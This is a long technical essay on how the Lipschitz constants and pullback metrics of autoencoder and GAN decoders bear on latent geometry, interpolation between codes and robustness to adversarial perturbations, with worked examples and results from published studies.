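The most distant pair gives the strongest bound, which is 0.8 if the two images are 50 apart and ε = 5. *Sharp Reconstruction Bounds for Autoencoders Using the Same Forward Map* (2026) uses a relative version of the bound. If the encoder and decoder both have Lipschitz constants of at most M, and reconstruction preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of every distance, then the encoder preserves at least a fraction (1 − δ)/M of every distance.

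A GAN has no encoder, so it needs another measure. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, define a normalised constant,

L′ = L × (average length of z) / (average length of D(z)).

Multiplying all the codes or all the outputs by a constant does not change L′, but moving the zero point does. If the decoder adds the same grey background to every image, the output vectors get longer and L′ falls, even though the differences between images stay the same.

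Using spread instead of length corrects this. The corrected measure is L times the spread of the codes divided by the spread of the outputs, where spread is the root mean square distance from the mean. It is never below 1, because a decoder can increase the typical distance between two random draws by at most a factor of L. Suppose L = 8, the code has 64 standard Gaussian coordinates, and the outputs have an average length of 60 and a spread of 25. L′ is then about 1.07, which looks almost ideal, but the corrected measure is 2.56.

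### Worst case and typical case

Removing the units does not change the fact that L describes a single direction. Suppose the Jacobian at some code has 100 singular values, one of them 20 and the other 99 equal to 1. The steepness there is 20. For a random step of length 1, the square of each component averages 1/100, so the mean squared change in the output is

(20² + 99 × 1²)/100 = 4.99,

and the root mean square change is about 2.2. Roughly one random step in 20 moves the output by more than 4, and fewer than one in a million move it by more than 10. A decoder whose singular values all equal 20 has the same constant, but every unit step moves its output by 20.

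An adversary who can compute gradients will look for the steep direction, so 20 is the relevant figure for security. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so 2.2 describes its effect better. The decoder may amplify a trained generator's errors by a factor between these two figures or below both. If the latent errors have mean zero and covariance matrix C, the expected squared output error is approximately the trace of JCJᵀ. With the Jacobian above, errors of length 0.1 move the output by 2 if they all lie in the steep direction, by 0.22 on average if they spread evenly over all directions, and by 0.1 if they have no component in the steep direction.

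The example is plausible. For one image tokenizer, Jeong and colleagues measured a largest squared sensitivity 408 times the smallest, or a ratio of about 20 to 1 in distance.

One can estimate both figures without computing the whole Jacobian. Random projections give the sum of the squared singular values, and *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) uses a randomised method to compute only the largest ones for a latent diffusion model's decoder.

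### The pullback metric and shortest paths

The pullback metric M(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z) contains the decoder's sensitivity in every direction at z. A small step v moves the output by a squared distance of about

‖J(z)v‖² = vᵀM(z)v.

The eigenvalues of M are the squared singular values of J. The largest eigenvalue is the square of the decoder's steepness, and the average of the eigenvalues is the mean squared response to a random unit step.

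Arvanitidis and colleagues use M to measure paths. If γ(t) runs from one code to another as t goes from 0 to 1, the length of the decoded path is

∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ M(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt.

The distance between two codes can be defined as the length of the shortest path between them, measured along the decoder's outputs. To find it, a program can place a chain of codes between the two endpoints and adjust them to minimise the sum of squared distances between successive outputs. Squaring the distances keeps the outputs evenly spaced, which minimising plain length would not do.

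A globe makes a good example. Let the code be a latitude a and a longitude b, both in radians, and let the decoder output the corresponding point on a sphere of radius 1:

D(a, b) = (cos a cos b, cos a sin b, sin a).

A decoder that maps latitude a and longitude to the unit sphere has a pullback metric with entries 1 and cos²a on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small step in latitude moves the output by the length of the step. A small step in longitude moves it by cos a times the length of the step, and this factor falls from 1 at the equator to 0 at the poles. The local steepness, which is the largest such factor over all directions, is 1 everywhere, so neither it nor the Lipschitz constant shows this variation.

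Two codes at latitude 60° whose longitudes differ by 120° are 2.09 apart in latent space. The straight line between them decodes to an arc of length 1.05 along the parallel. The shortest path on the sphere has length 0.90 and bends toward the pole, reaching latitude 74°, like the route of a long-distance flight.

Rescaling or swirling the codes changes a path's coordinates but not the decoded path, so shortest-path distances do not depend on the coordinates. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models generate the same distribution, their shortest-path distances agree. The proof assumes that the decoders are smooth and injective, cover the same surface, and have Jacobians of full rank. Straight-line distances between codes agree in general only if the surface is flat, meaning it can be unrolled without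 stretching.

To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Shortest-path distances varied less across models, relative to their averages, than straight-line distances did. This held for handwritten digits and for CelebA, where the decoder was not guaranteed to be injective. Repeatability alone does not make a distance useful. Syrota and colleagues point out that if the distance between any two different codes were always 1, it would be perfectly repeatable but reveal almost nothing.

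Arvanitidis and colleagues offer evidence that measuring sensitivity this way is useful. They trained VAEs on three digits at a time and clustered the codes with k-means, using each kind of distance in turn. The table shows the F-measure, which scores how well the clusters matched the true digits.

| Digits | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
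| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

The prior pulls all the codes together, so the groups for different digits touch. But the decoder's output changes quickly where one digit turns into another, so paths across that boundary are long under the metric. Two codes on opposite sides of the boundary can therefore be farther apart than two codes at opposite ends of the same group. The metric in this experiment also included a term for the decoder's uncertainty, so the Jacobian alone may not explain the whole improvement.

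### Training the metric to be flat

Each shortest path requires its own optimisation, which is too slow for applications that compare thousands of codes. Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Flat Latent Manifolds with VAEs*, train the decoder so that straight lines are already close to the shortest paths. They add the penalty

‖M(z) − c²I‖², averaged over codes z,

where c² is the current average of the diagonal entries of M. If the penalty reaches zero, every singular value of the Jacobian equals c, and the decoder multiplies the length of every small step by c. Since c follows the network, the penalty does not limit the decoder's overall steepness. Without the c²I term it would simply push the Jacobian toward zero, and in their test this version did not produce a flat latent space.

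The location of the penalty matters too. When Chen and colleagues applied it only at the codes of training data, the decoder stayed very sensitive in the empty regions between groups. They therefore also applied it at random points on the line through two codes, including some slightly beyond either code.

For recordings of human movement and a two-dimensional latent space, decoded straight lines averaged 1.02 times the length of the shortest paths with the penalty and 1.23 times without it. For handwritten digits, the ratios were 1.01 with the penalty and 1.13 without it. The method worked less well with five latent dimensions. Measured in latent space, straight lines then averaged only 0.59 times the length of the shortest paths, compared with 0.93 in two dimensions, although both ratios also depend on a setting in the search for shortest paths.

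Chen and colleagues also used straight-line distances between 128-number codes to track pedestrians in videos. A tracker that ignored appearance confused one person with another 1,486 times. Adding codes from a VAE without the flatness penalty reduced this to 693, and adding the penalty reduced it to 598. Most of the improvement came from using appearance at all, but the penalty brought the count close to the 585 errors made by a network trained on labelled identities.

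A flat metric is impossible for some data. No flat map of the globe preserves all distances up to scale, and neither can a decoder whose outputs cover part of a sphere. The penalty then cannot reach zero, and training produces a compromise. Zhan and colleagues call a penalty admissible if its best solutions are the same for every distribution that covers the same data surface. A penalty that requires unattainable flatness is generally not admissible, because the regions that contribute the most training codes have the most influence on the compromise. Changing how often different kinds of image appear in the training data could therefore change the latent geometry, even if the range of possible images stayed the same.

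### Holes in the data

The pullback metric describes the surface the decoder has learned. Where there are no data, the shape of that surface depends on the decoder's built-in smoothness, and Hauberg argues that this makes shortest paths misleading.

Hauberg's test used 200 noisy points from a closed curve in 1,000 dimensions, with their latent codes arranged around a circle. The correct shortest paths follow the circle. A smooth neural decoder interpolated across the empty middle, and its shortest paths cut almost straight through. A kernel method did worse because its output became constant away from the data. This made its metric nearly zero there, so a path could cross the empty space while adding almost no length.

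To keep paths near the data, the metric must be large where data are missing. A Jacobian penalty has the opposite effect, because it flattens the decoder wherever fitting the data does not require it to change. The smoothing that protects against errors in the code can therefore leave the metric small across a gap in the data.

Hauberg's solution is to include the decoder's uncertainty. Suppose that the decoder produces an average output μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every output value, so that x = μ(z) + σ(z)ε with standard Gaussian noise ε. Arvanitidis and colleagues show that the expected pullback metric is

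J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of μ and σ. The cross terms vanish because ε averages to zero. The sum is also the ordinary pullback metric of a decoder that outputs μ and σ side by side.

For example, suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and μ(z) = z. The shortest path between opposite points then has length 2 and passes through the centre of the circle, where there are no data. Suppose the decoder also has an output with mean 0 and standard deviation √8(1 − r) at distance r from the centre. Together, μ and σ now trace a cone of radius 1 and height √8, whose slanted side has length 3. Cut open and laid flat, the cone is a 120° slice of a disc of radius 3. The two points are 60° apart on its rim, so the straight line between them has length 3. On the original disc, this path stays at least about 0.87 from the centre, so it runs close to the circle. The path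 along the circle itself has length 3.14.

σ lengthens a path only where it changes. If σ were large but constant across the middle of the hole, J_σ would be zero there, and only the edge of the hole would act as a barrier.

An ordinary VAE does not provide suitable values of σ. Training fits σ only where there are data, and a smooth network fills the gaps with similar values, so σ can be small in regions with no training data. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead predict the inverse variance with a network whose output tends toward zero far from the data, which makes σ grow there.

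In Hauberg's test, the largest gap between the estimated and true paths averaged 2.83 for both a plain autoencoder and an ordinary VAE, but 0.79 for a VAE with the new variance network. The estimated path lengths correlated well with the true ones in all three models, at 0.975, 0.975 and 0.983 respectively. A metric without uncertainty may therefore rank distances adequately even if its paths go through the wrong places.

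An ensemble of decoders can also be used to measure uncertainty. *Curveball Steering* (2026) averages the pullback metrics of separately trained decoders. This average equals the metric of the mean decoder plus a term for how much the individual Jacobians differ, so distances grow where the decoders differ in how their output changes.

It is less clear how much these holes matter for real images. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that straight latent lines were close to shortest paths for faces and for photographs of house numbers. Hauberg attributes such results to the missing uncertainty term. But Syrota and colleagues included uncertainty by using an ensemble of eight decoders, and in their face example, the images along the straight line and the shortest path still looked very similar. This is only one pair of faces, but it suggests that the circle exaggerates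 the problem for some datasets.

### Choosing the output distance

The pullback metric and the Lipschitz constant both depend on how one measures differences between outputs. Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how different two images look. If a 64×64 colour image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes by one pixel reverses every value. The two images are 111 apart, the largest possible distance, but a viewer would hardly notice the change.

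An alternative is to compare visual features, as a perceptual loss does. If Φ is the network that extracts them and J_Φ is its Jacobian at the decoded image, the pullback metric becomes

JᵀJ_ΦᵀJ_ΦJ.

Jeong and colleagues' method accepts either pixels or features. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) lists another option, the Fisher–Rao metric, which compares the decoder's output probability distributions. If these distributions are Gaussians with fixed variance, the metric reduces to the distance between their means, up to a constant factor.

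With changing variance, the Fisher–Rao metric can work against Hauberg's correction. For a single Gaussian output, the squared length of a small change is

(dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ²,

so a given shift in the mean counts only a tenth as much when σ is ten times larger. Very uncertain regions can then become cheap to cross, because distributions that overlap heavily are hard to tell apart. The expected pullback metric has no such discount.

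Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units of measurement, which makes it easier to choose an output distance than to interpret a latent one. This argument is good for joint angles or pressures but weaker for photographs. A feature distance also complicates guarantees. If the decoder has a Lipschitz bound of L in pixel distance and the feature network Φ has Lipschitz constant K, the decoder's bound in feature distance is K·L, and the available bounds on K for deep networks are often very loose.

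### What local measurements cannot guarantee

Researchers who want a global bound can accept the point about units. They can standardise the codes and choose an output distance before imposing the bound. They object to the pullback metric because it describes the decoder's sensitivity only at the codes where someone computes it.

Suppose a decoder is dangerously steep on 0.1% of the codes a generator produces. A check of 100 random codes would miss the steep region 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 codes to have a 95% chance of hitting it. If 10,000 random codes all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the generator's codes would fail. That may be enough to judge average image quality, but it gives no assurance about codes from a different generator or codes chosen by an adversary.

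Chen and colleagues' results support this objection, because their decoder remained sensitive between groups until they applied the penalty there too. Jeong and colleagues average the metric over codes, which works for distributing protection across directions but can hide a few very steep places. Some theorems also need a condition that holds everywhere. For example, Fawzi and colleagues' limits on the robustness of classifiers assume a bound on how much the generator's output changes between any two codes.

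*Sparsifying dimensionality reduction of PDE solution data with Bregman learning* (2024) compresses latent codes further after training. It sets the permitted latent error by dividing an output tolerance by an estimate of the decoder's Lipschitz constant. If that estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the output error can reach ten times the tolerance.

There are intermediate options. *Taming VAEs* (2018) considers a Lipschitz constraint that applies only to pairs of codes within a chosen distance of each other, and Xu and Sivaranjani's method certifies a bound over a chosen ball of codes. A third possibility is to limit how fast the Jacobian itself changes. If

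‖J(z) − J(z′)‖ ≤ H‖z − z′‖,

a measured steepness of s at one code guarantees a steepness of at most s + Hr within distance r of it. For s = 2, H = 10 and r = 0.05, the guarantee is 2.5. The value of H must hold throughout the ball, however, so the engineer still needs a proof about codes that nobody has tested.

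## Does a smaller constant give better interpolation?

To blend two images or shapes, a program can decode the points on the straight line between their codes z₀ and z₁:

z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁, for t from 0 to 1.

In linear interpolation, much of the line between two codes may lie far from any training code, so a bound that holds at every code should be useful.

### The largest step the output can take

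Suppose the program goes from z₀ to z₁ in N equal steps. Each step changes the code by (z₁ − z₀)/N, so by the definition of the Lipschitz constant it moves the output by at most

L‖z₁ − z₀‖/N.

Two random codes with 64 standard Gaussian coordinates are typically about 11 apart. If L = 8 and we interpolate between them in 100 equal steps, each step changes the output by at most about 0.9. Using 200 steps halves this limit, and a smaller L also lowers it.

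The bound limits jumps. It does not require the intermediate outputs to look like anything in the data.

### The smoothest path is a double exposure

Let x₀ and x₁ be two photographs a distance d apart, with codes z₀ and z₁. Suppose a decoder cross-fades between them, outputting (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ at the code (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁. Its Lipschitz constant along this line is d/‖z₁ − z₀‖. No decoder that maps z₀ to x₀ and z₁ to x₁ can have a smaller constant, because the definition requires d ≤ L‖z₁ − z₀‖. But the midpoint of the cross-fade is a double exposure, so a smaller constant does not guarantee better interpolation.

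The cross-fade is also the only path with this constant. At the minimum, the output at t is at most td from x₀ and at most (1 − t)d from x₁. These two limits add up to d, which is the full distance between the photographs, so the output has to lie on the straight line between them. If the decoder's constant is k times the minimum, its midpoint can differ from the double exposure by at most

(d/2)√(k² − 1).

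For k = 1.1 this is 0.23d.

A decoder needs a larger constant to show an object moving than to cross-fade between two images. Take a white square, 16 pixels on each side, that moves 16 pixels to the right on a black background. The first and last images are √512 ≈ 22.6 apart. Moving the square by one pixel fills a column of 16 pixels in front and clears another behind, a distance of √32 ≈ 5.7, so the 16 steps add up to about 90.5. A decoder that slides the square at constant speed therefore has four times the constant of one that cross-fades. Halfway through, the sliding decoder shows a white square, while the cross-fading decoder, despite its smaller constant, shows a grey rectangle 32 pixels wide.

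When distance is measured in pixels, the smallest possible constant can give worse interpolation than a larger one. A limit on the constant well above the minimum still prevents sudden jumps without forcing a cross-fade. But if the data fall into separate groups, any continuous decoder that covers two of them must produce some implausible outputs in between.

### Penalising the product of learned layer bounds

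In 2022, Liu and colleagues published the best-known attempt to improve interpolation with a Lipschitz penalty, for three-dimensional shapes. They found that a fixed bound was hard to choose. A bound of 1.4 per layer was enough to fit one pair of two-dimensional shapes but too low for another, so they learned the bounds during training.

Each layer i has a trainable number cᵢ that sets a bound of softplus(cᵢ) = log(1 + exp(cᵢ)), which is always positive. If the absolute values in a row of the layer's weight matrix add up to more than the bound, the layer scales the row down to meet it. With a bound of 2, the row (3, −1) becomes (1.5, −0.5), but the row (1, 0.5) stays as it is. This limits the layer's Lipschitz constant when one measures a vector by its largest coordinate instead of its Euclidean length. The training loss is

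task loss + α × softplus(c₁) × softplus(c₂) × … × softplus(c_K),

where α sets the strength of the penalty on the product bound.

Two alternatives worked less well. Adding up the squared layer norms doesn't account for how the norms multiply across layers, so the same penalty weight had different effects on networks of 5 and 10 layers. Taking the logarithm of the product turns it into a sum, but this penalty has no minimum, because it falls without limit as any layer's bound approaches zero. In one large network, a layer's bound was still falling after a week of training.

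The bound also covers the network's other input, a position in space. A true signed distance changes by one unit per unit of position, which would limit how far the bound could fall. Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the position by 100 before feeding it in, so that the network's output could change slowly with the latent code and still follow the shape's surface.

With a torus at code 0 and a double torus at code 1, an ordinary network produced broken shapes for codes in between. The penalised network changed one shape smoothly into the other and also gave smooth results for codes somewhat outside that range. This penalty applies at every code, unlike the slope penalty in the cat-and-circle test, so moving the change elsewhere does not avoid it.

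The numerical tests covered related tasks.

| Measurement | Ordinary network | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: largest squared Jacobian norm | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Digits: average output change after a perturbation | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Digits: largest output change after a perturbation | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Chairs: average Chamfer distance | 0.0343 | 0.0013 |
| Chairs: average Hausdorff distance | 0.3441 | 0.1270 |

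For the perturbation test, Liu and colleagues changed each of 32 code coordinates by 0.05, in the direction that increased the reconstruction error. The penalty roughly halved the resulting changes in signed distance. It hardly affected the average squared Jacobian norm, which was 1.009 with the penalty and 1.021 without it, so it mainly lowered the norm's peaks.

For the chairs, they deleted the right half of each set of surface points and adjusted the latent code until the decoded surface fitted the remaining half. The penalty reduced the Chamfer distance, which averages the gaps between the completed chair and the true one, by a factor of 26. It reduced the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap, by a factor of 2.7. This is good evidence that a smaller Lipschitz constant in the decoder helps a search through latent space.

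The penalty adds little computation to training and none to decoding. In a two-dimensional interpolation test, it slowed training by 13%, from 265.83 to 229.95 epochs (passes through the training data) per second.

The evidence on interpolation itself consists of pictures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "behaves similarly to linear interpolation" of the shapes, and that blends between animals may not be realistic animals. The minimum-constant argument may explain this, since the penalty pushes the network toward the straightest path between the outputs.

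Signed distances make this less of a problem than it is for photographs. Averaging the signed distances of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 2 gives an ideal blend, a circle of radius 1.5. But for two circles of radius 1 with centres 6 apart, the average is at least 2 everywhere. A surface exists only where the signed distance is zero, so the halfway shape is empty. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing shapes by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far material has to move to turn one shape into the other. The shortest path under that distance would slide one circle to the other's position.

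### Training the midpoints to look real

A second approach trains the decoder on the blends. In *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) wanted intermediate outputs that look like real data and change gradually in meaning from one end to the other. Gradual change in meaning is hard to define for most data, so they trained for realistic outputs and checked whether gradual change followed.

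Their method adds a critic network to an ordinary autoencoder. The autoencoder mixes two codes in proportions a and 1 − a, with a between 0 and 0.5, and decodes the result. The critic tries to recover a from the output, and the autoencoder tries to make the critic answer 0, as it should for an unmixed image. The autoencoder's loss is

‖x − D(E(x))‖² + λ × (critic's answer for the blend)².

A double exposure reveals its mixing proportion, so the critic penalises it. But the decoder could avoid the penalty by reproducing the nearer image over each half of the line and switching abruptly in the middle, which would leave the critic nothing to detect. A Lipschitz limit would prevent the abrupt switch but allow the double exposure, so each method prevents the failure that the other allows.

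Berthelot and colleagues tested this on images of a 16-pixel line that starts at the centre and points in some direction. Two such images have one correct interpolation, in which the line rotates at constant speed the short way round. They used two scores, both of which are 0 for a perfect interpolation.

- Mean Distance is the average cosine distance from each intermediate image to the nearest true line image. Halfway through a cross-fade of two perpendicular lines, this distance is about 0.29.
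- Smoothness is the largest single change of angle as a share of the total change, minus the share that each step would have at constant speed. For a blend that switches all at once, it is close to 1.

An autoencoder with dropout, which randomly removes parts of the code during training, had a Mean Distance of 0.00285 but a Smoothness of 0.74. Its images were realistic, but it tended to repeat the first image and then jump to the second. An adversarial autoencoder, which uses a critic to match the codes to a prior, had the smoothest rotation of the existing models, at 0.14, but its images were lower quality in the middle. A denoising autoencoder often produced cross-fades. The autoencoder with the interpolation critic had the best score on both measures, although it sometimes rotated the line the long way round.

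The VAE's intermediate images also looked realistic, but the angle did not follow a smooth or short path. Because VAE training discourages a steep decoder, this is limited evidence that smoothing alone does not produce good interpolation. Berthelot and colleagues did not measure any decoder's steepness, which is why the evidence is limited. For photographs, they had no correct answer to compare with and judged the blends by eye.

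### Measuring change as a viewer sees it

For photographs, researchers usually replace pixel distance with a perceptual distance. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced both StyleGAN, a generator of faces, and a score called perceptual path length. They move a short way ε = 0.0001 along the path between two random codes, measure the perceptual difference d between the two outputs, and average

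d/ε²

over 100,000 random positions and pairs. The measure d compares features from an image-recognition network, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. It behaves like a squared distance, hence the division by ε².

This score is closely related to the Jacobian. Let v be the difference between the two codes and J_Φ the Jacobian of the weighted features. For small ε, d/ε² is approximately

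‖J_Φ J v‖²,

the squared speed of the output in feature space. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the score stays the same if the codes are rescaled, because v and J change in opposite proportions. It is an average over typical paths, however, so it can miss a rare jump. A generator that makes the same face for every code scores 0.

Karras and colleagues measured paths both in the Gaussian code z and in the intermediate code w that StyleGAN's mapping network computes from it. They used straight lines for w but spherical interpolation for z, which follows an arc that keeps the code's length nearly constant. Two random codes with 512 Gaussian coordinates each have a length of about 22.6, but the midpoint of the straight line between them has a length of only about 16. Random codes are almost never that short, so the generator has had hardly any training on such codes.

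| Generator | Path in | FID | Whole path | Endpoints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 415.3 |
| Traditional with mapping network | z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 902.0 |
| Traditional with mapping network | w | 4.87 | 324.5 | 212.2 |
| StyleGAN | w | 4.40 | 234.0 | 195.9 |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator improved its images but more than doubled the path length in z. The path in w was shorter than the original path in z. The same generator can therefore interpolate well between codes of one kind and badly between codes of another, and a steep map from z does not harm interpolation in w.

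Karras and colleagues get lower scores in w when they measure only at the endpoints of the paths, so the output changes faster in the middle. They attribute this to parts of the paths that lie outside the region of codes the mapping network produces. They also found that path lengths rose slowly late in training while FID continued to improve, and left open whether this conflict can be avoided.

Perceptual path length depends on both how long a path is and how unevenly the output changes along it. If the output covers a perceptual distance of 10 at constant speed, the average squared speed is 100. If the same change happens in a tenth of the path, the average is 1,000, the same as for a path of length 31.6 at constant speed. *Few-shot Image Generation with Mixup-based Distance Learning* (2021) separates the two effects by dividing each of 5,000 paths into 10 parts and reporting both the mean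 and the standard deviation of the perceptual distances. The outputs of some generators it tested changed in steps. *Smooth image-to-image translations with latent space interpolations* (2022) argues that distances between neighbouring points can be far from normally distributed, which makes their standard deviation a poor summary, and proposes a different score based on the same features.

*Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) still uses perceptual path length, but divides each path into equal intervals and adds up the results instead of using random positions. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for better paths through a fixed decoder and compares three between the same two images. On a score of perceptual change between successive frames, straight lines had 0.51 and spherical paths 0.48. With features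 from a network trained to resist small perturbations, the scores were 0.83 and 0.64. A shortest path under the decoder's pullback metric, computed with these robust features, scored much lower on both. Some of that advantage is expected because the method chose the path to change evenly in those features. The decoder was the same for all three paths, so its Lipschitz constant cannot explain the differences.

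### Recent tests on faces and text

In large image generators, an autoencoder can reconstruct well and still interpolate badly. Luan, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation*, needed to average face codes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator. They found straight-line interpolation reliable only when the two faces were closely aligned. The midpoints were implausible in three examples where the faces differed in pose or layout, while the whole sequence looked coherent in three others where the faces were aligned. Spherical interpolation also required close alignment.

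Luan and colleagues attribute this to the curved shape of the surface of realistic images. There may also be a simpler reason. The code in Stable Diffusion is a grid whose cells mostly describe separate patches of the picture, so averaging the codes of two misaligned faces can mix one person's eye with the other's cheek, much as a cross-fade does. Making the decoder less steep would not align the faces. Six examples from one autoencoder are too few to establish the cause, and Luan and colleagues did not vary or measure the decoder's Lipschitz constant.

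A more systematic comparison exists for text. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin et al., 2026) took 100 random pairs of 128-token texts and decoded 101 equally spaced points between the codes of each pair. It scored the results by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2 Large, predicts a text. Lower values indicate more fluent text.

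They compared four latent spaces built on the same frozen language model. One used the model's internal states directly as codes and gave the least fluent midpoints. Two used separately trained encoders, and adding explicit smoothing to the encoder's training helped only slightly. For the fourth, they trained the encoder, decoder and diffusion model together. Its highest perplexity along the interpolation path was about a third as high as in a matching system whose encoder they had trained first and then frozen.

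All four systems had the same perplexity at the endpoints, because each reconstructed real texts accurately, so better reconstruction cannot explain the difference in the middle. The jointly trained system and its frozen counterpart also added the same amount of noise to the decoder's input during training. The comparison therefore suggests that the arrangement of the codes matters a great deal, beyond any smoothing of the decoder by noise.

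Other experiments by Meshchaninov and colleagues do support smoothing. Interpolated texts were much less fluent when the decoder's input had very little noise, and more noise improved them up to a point. The reconstruction loss also mattered. Training the decoder to recover the exact tokens from noisy codes forces all codes apart, even those of similar texts. Interpolation was smoother when the decoder was trained to recover the language model's internal states, which lets similar texts keep nearby codes.

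Perplexity can be misleading because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Meshchaninov and colleagues raised the noise from 3 to 4, the perplexity of newly generated texts improved from 66 to 38. But Mauve, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely generated texts match real ones, fell from 89.1 to 0.4 because the texts had become repetitive. Perplexity also doesn't measure meaning, so a path through fluent sentences on unrelated subjects would score well.

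### What a decisive test would hold fixed

None of these studies isolates the effect of the constant. Liu and colleagues varied the constant and assigned the codes by hand, which fixed the latent scale, but they did not score the blends. Meshchaninov and colleagues scored the blends and matched the endpoints, but the latent spaces they compared differed in more than the decoder's steepness.

A better experiment would train one architecture under several limits on L and keep three other things the same.

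1. Reconstruction quality should match on held-out data. A decoder that blurs its outputs brings the endpoints closer together, so every measure of change along the path falls even if the blend is no better.
2. The codes should have the same spread, because L depends on their scale.
3. One perceptual measure, chosen beforehand, should apply to every model. In pixel distance a cross-fade is the shortest path between two photographs, but in feature distance it may be a long detour.

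The experimenter should score the realism of the midpoints separately from the evenness of the steps, and report measured steepness along the paths as well as the product bound. Dividing the decoder's constant by d/‖z₁ − z₀‖, the smallest constant possible for each pair of endpoints, would also help. If the cross-fade argument applies to trained decoders, lowering this ratio should keep making the steps more even. Realism should improve at first, as sudden changes disappear, and then get worse as the ratio approaches 1 and the midpoints turn into double exposures.

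## Does a Lipschitz decoder protect against adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack makes a small change to a network's input to cause a large change in its output. A Lipschitz decoder can help an autoencoder withstand such attacks, but only if the encoder is smooth too. However, a smooth decoder can make classifiers more vulnerable. If it generates the images from many latent coordinates, fairly small changes can fool every classifier of those images.

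### How to attack an autoencoder

In a latent attack, the attacker adds a small perturbation δ to an image x to make its reconstruction look like a target image t. The attacker searches for a δ that brings the code of x + δ close to the code of t, so that the decoder produces an image resembling t. In a maximum damage attack, there is no target, and the attacker searches for the δ, up to some length, that changes the reconstruction the most. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows that such attacks on a single image can move its code to very different regions of a VAE's two-dimensional latent space.

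Adversarial attacks also threaten VAEs that work with data other than images. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case on FIRE, a VAE that predicts the radio channel from a base station to a phone. Other researchers have used radio hardware to degrade FIRE's predictions in the real world.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) shows that an attacker who can alter the latent code directly can ruin a VAE's outputs. A limit on the decoder's Lipschitz constant fully protects against such changes up to a known size. If the attacker can alter only the input image, the encoder's Lipschitz constant matters just as much.

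### The margin that Lipschitz constants guarantee

A VAE adds fresh noise to its codes, so even an unchanged image gives a slightly different reconstruction each time. Barrett and colleagues therefore define robustness as a probability. Let z be a code drawn for x and z_δ a code drawn for x + δ, each with its own noise. The VAE has a robustness margin of R at x if

P( ‖D(z_δ) − D(z)‖ ≤ r ) > p for every δ shorter than R.

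Here r is the change in the reconstruction that the user will tolerate and p is the required probability.

The Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder give a lower bound on this margin. Let a be the decoder's constant, b the constant of the encoder's mean μ, and σ the vector of noise standard deviations, which is the same for every image.

1. The reconstructions can differ by more than r only if the codes differ by more than r/a.
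2. The means of the two codes differ by at most b‖δ‖. The two independent noise draws add 2‖σ‖² to the mean squared distance, which is therefore at most b²‖δ‖² + 2‖σ‖².
3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the codes differ by more than r/a is at most a²(b²‖δ‖² + 2‖σ‖²)/r².

Barrett and colleagues use a looser estimate of the noise, with 4‖σ‖² in place of 2‖σ‖². Setting the resulting chance equal to 1 − p and solving for ‖δ‖ gives their global margin:

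R ≥ (1/b) √( (1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ).

With r = 8, p = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the expression under the root is 1.28 − 0.04 = 1.24 if both constants are 5, and the guaranteed margin is about 0.22. If both constants are 10, the expression is 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28, and the margin is about 0.05.

These figures are best reproduced from the probability bound in Barrett and colleagues' Theorem 1, because their Lemma 2, which covers noise that varies with the image, has 4‖σ‖ where the derivation gives 4‖σ‖². Without the square, the expression for constants of 10 becomes 0.32 − 0.4, which is negative, so the guarantee seems to vanish. When the noise varies with the image, the attacker can influence the noise too. If the noise's standard deviation also has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the margin for constants of 5 falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

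A margin of 0.22 is small. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, it allows a change of about two grey levels out of 255 in each pixel, and a margin of 0.05 allows about half a level. The tolerance is large, since a distance of 8 is the same as turning 64 pixels from black to white, which may be enough to change one digit into another.

Some of this weakness comes from the proof. Without noise, the definition of the Lipschitz constant guarantees a margin of r/(ab), or 0.32 for constants of 5, but the Markov bound gives only 0.23. The calculation also ignores the sigmoid at the end of Barrett and colleagues' decoders, which lowers a nominal constant of 5 to at most 1.25. Setting a to 1.25 raises the guaranteed margin from 0.22 to 0.90.

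### Why a limit on the decoder is not enough

Rescaling the codes, noise included, leaves the guaranteed margin unchanged, which is easier to see if we rewrite it as

R ≥ (1/(ab)) √( (1 − p)r² − 4a²‖σ‖² ).

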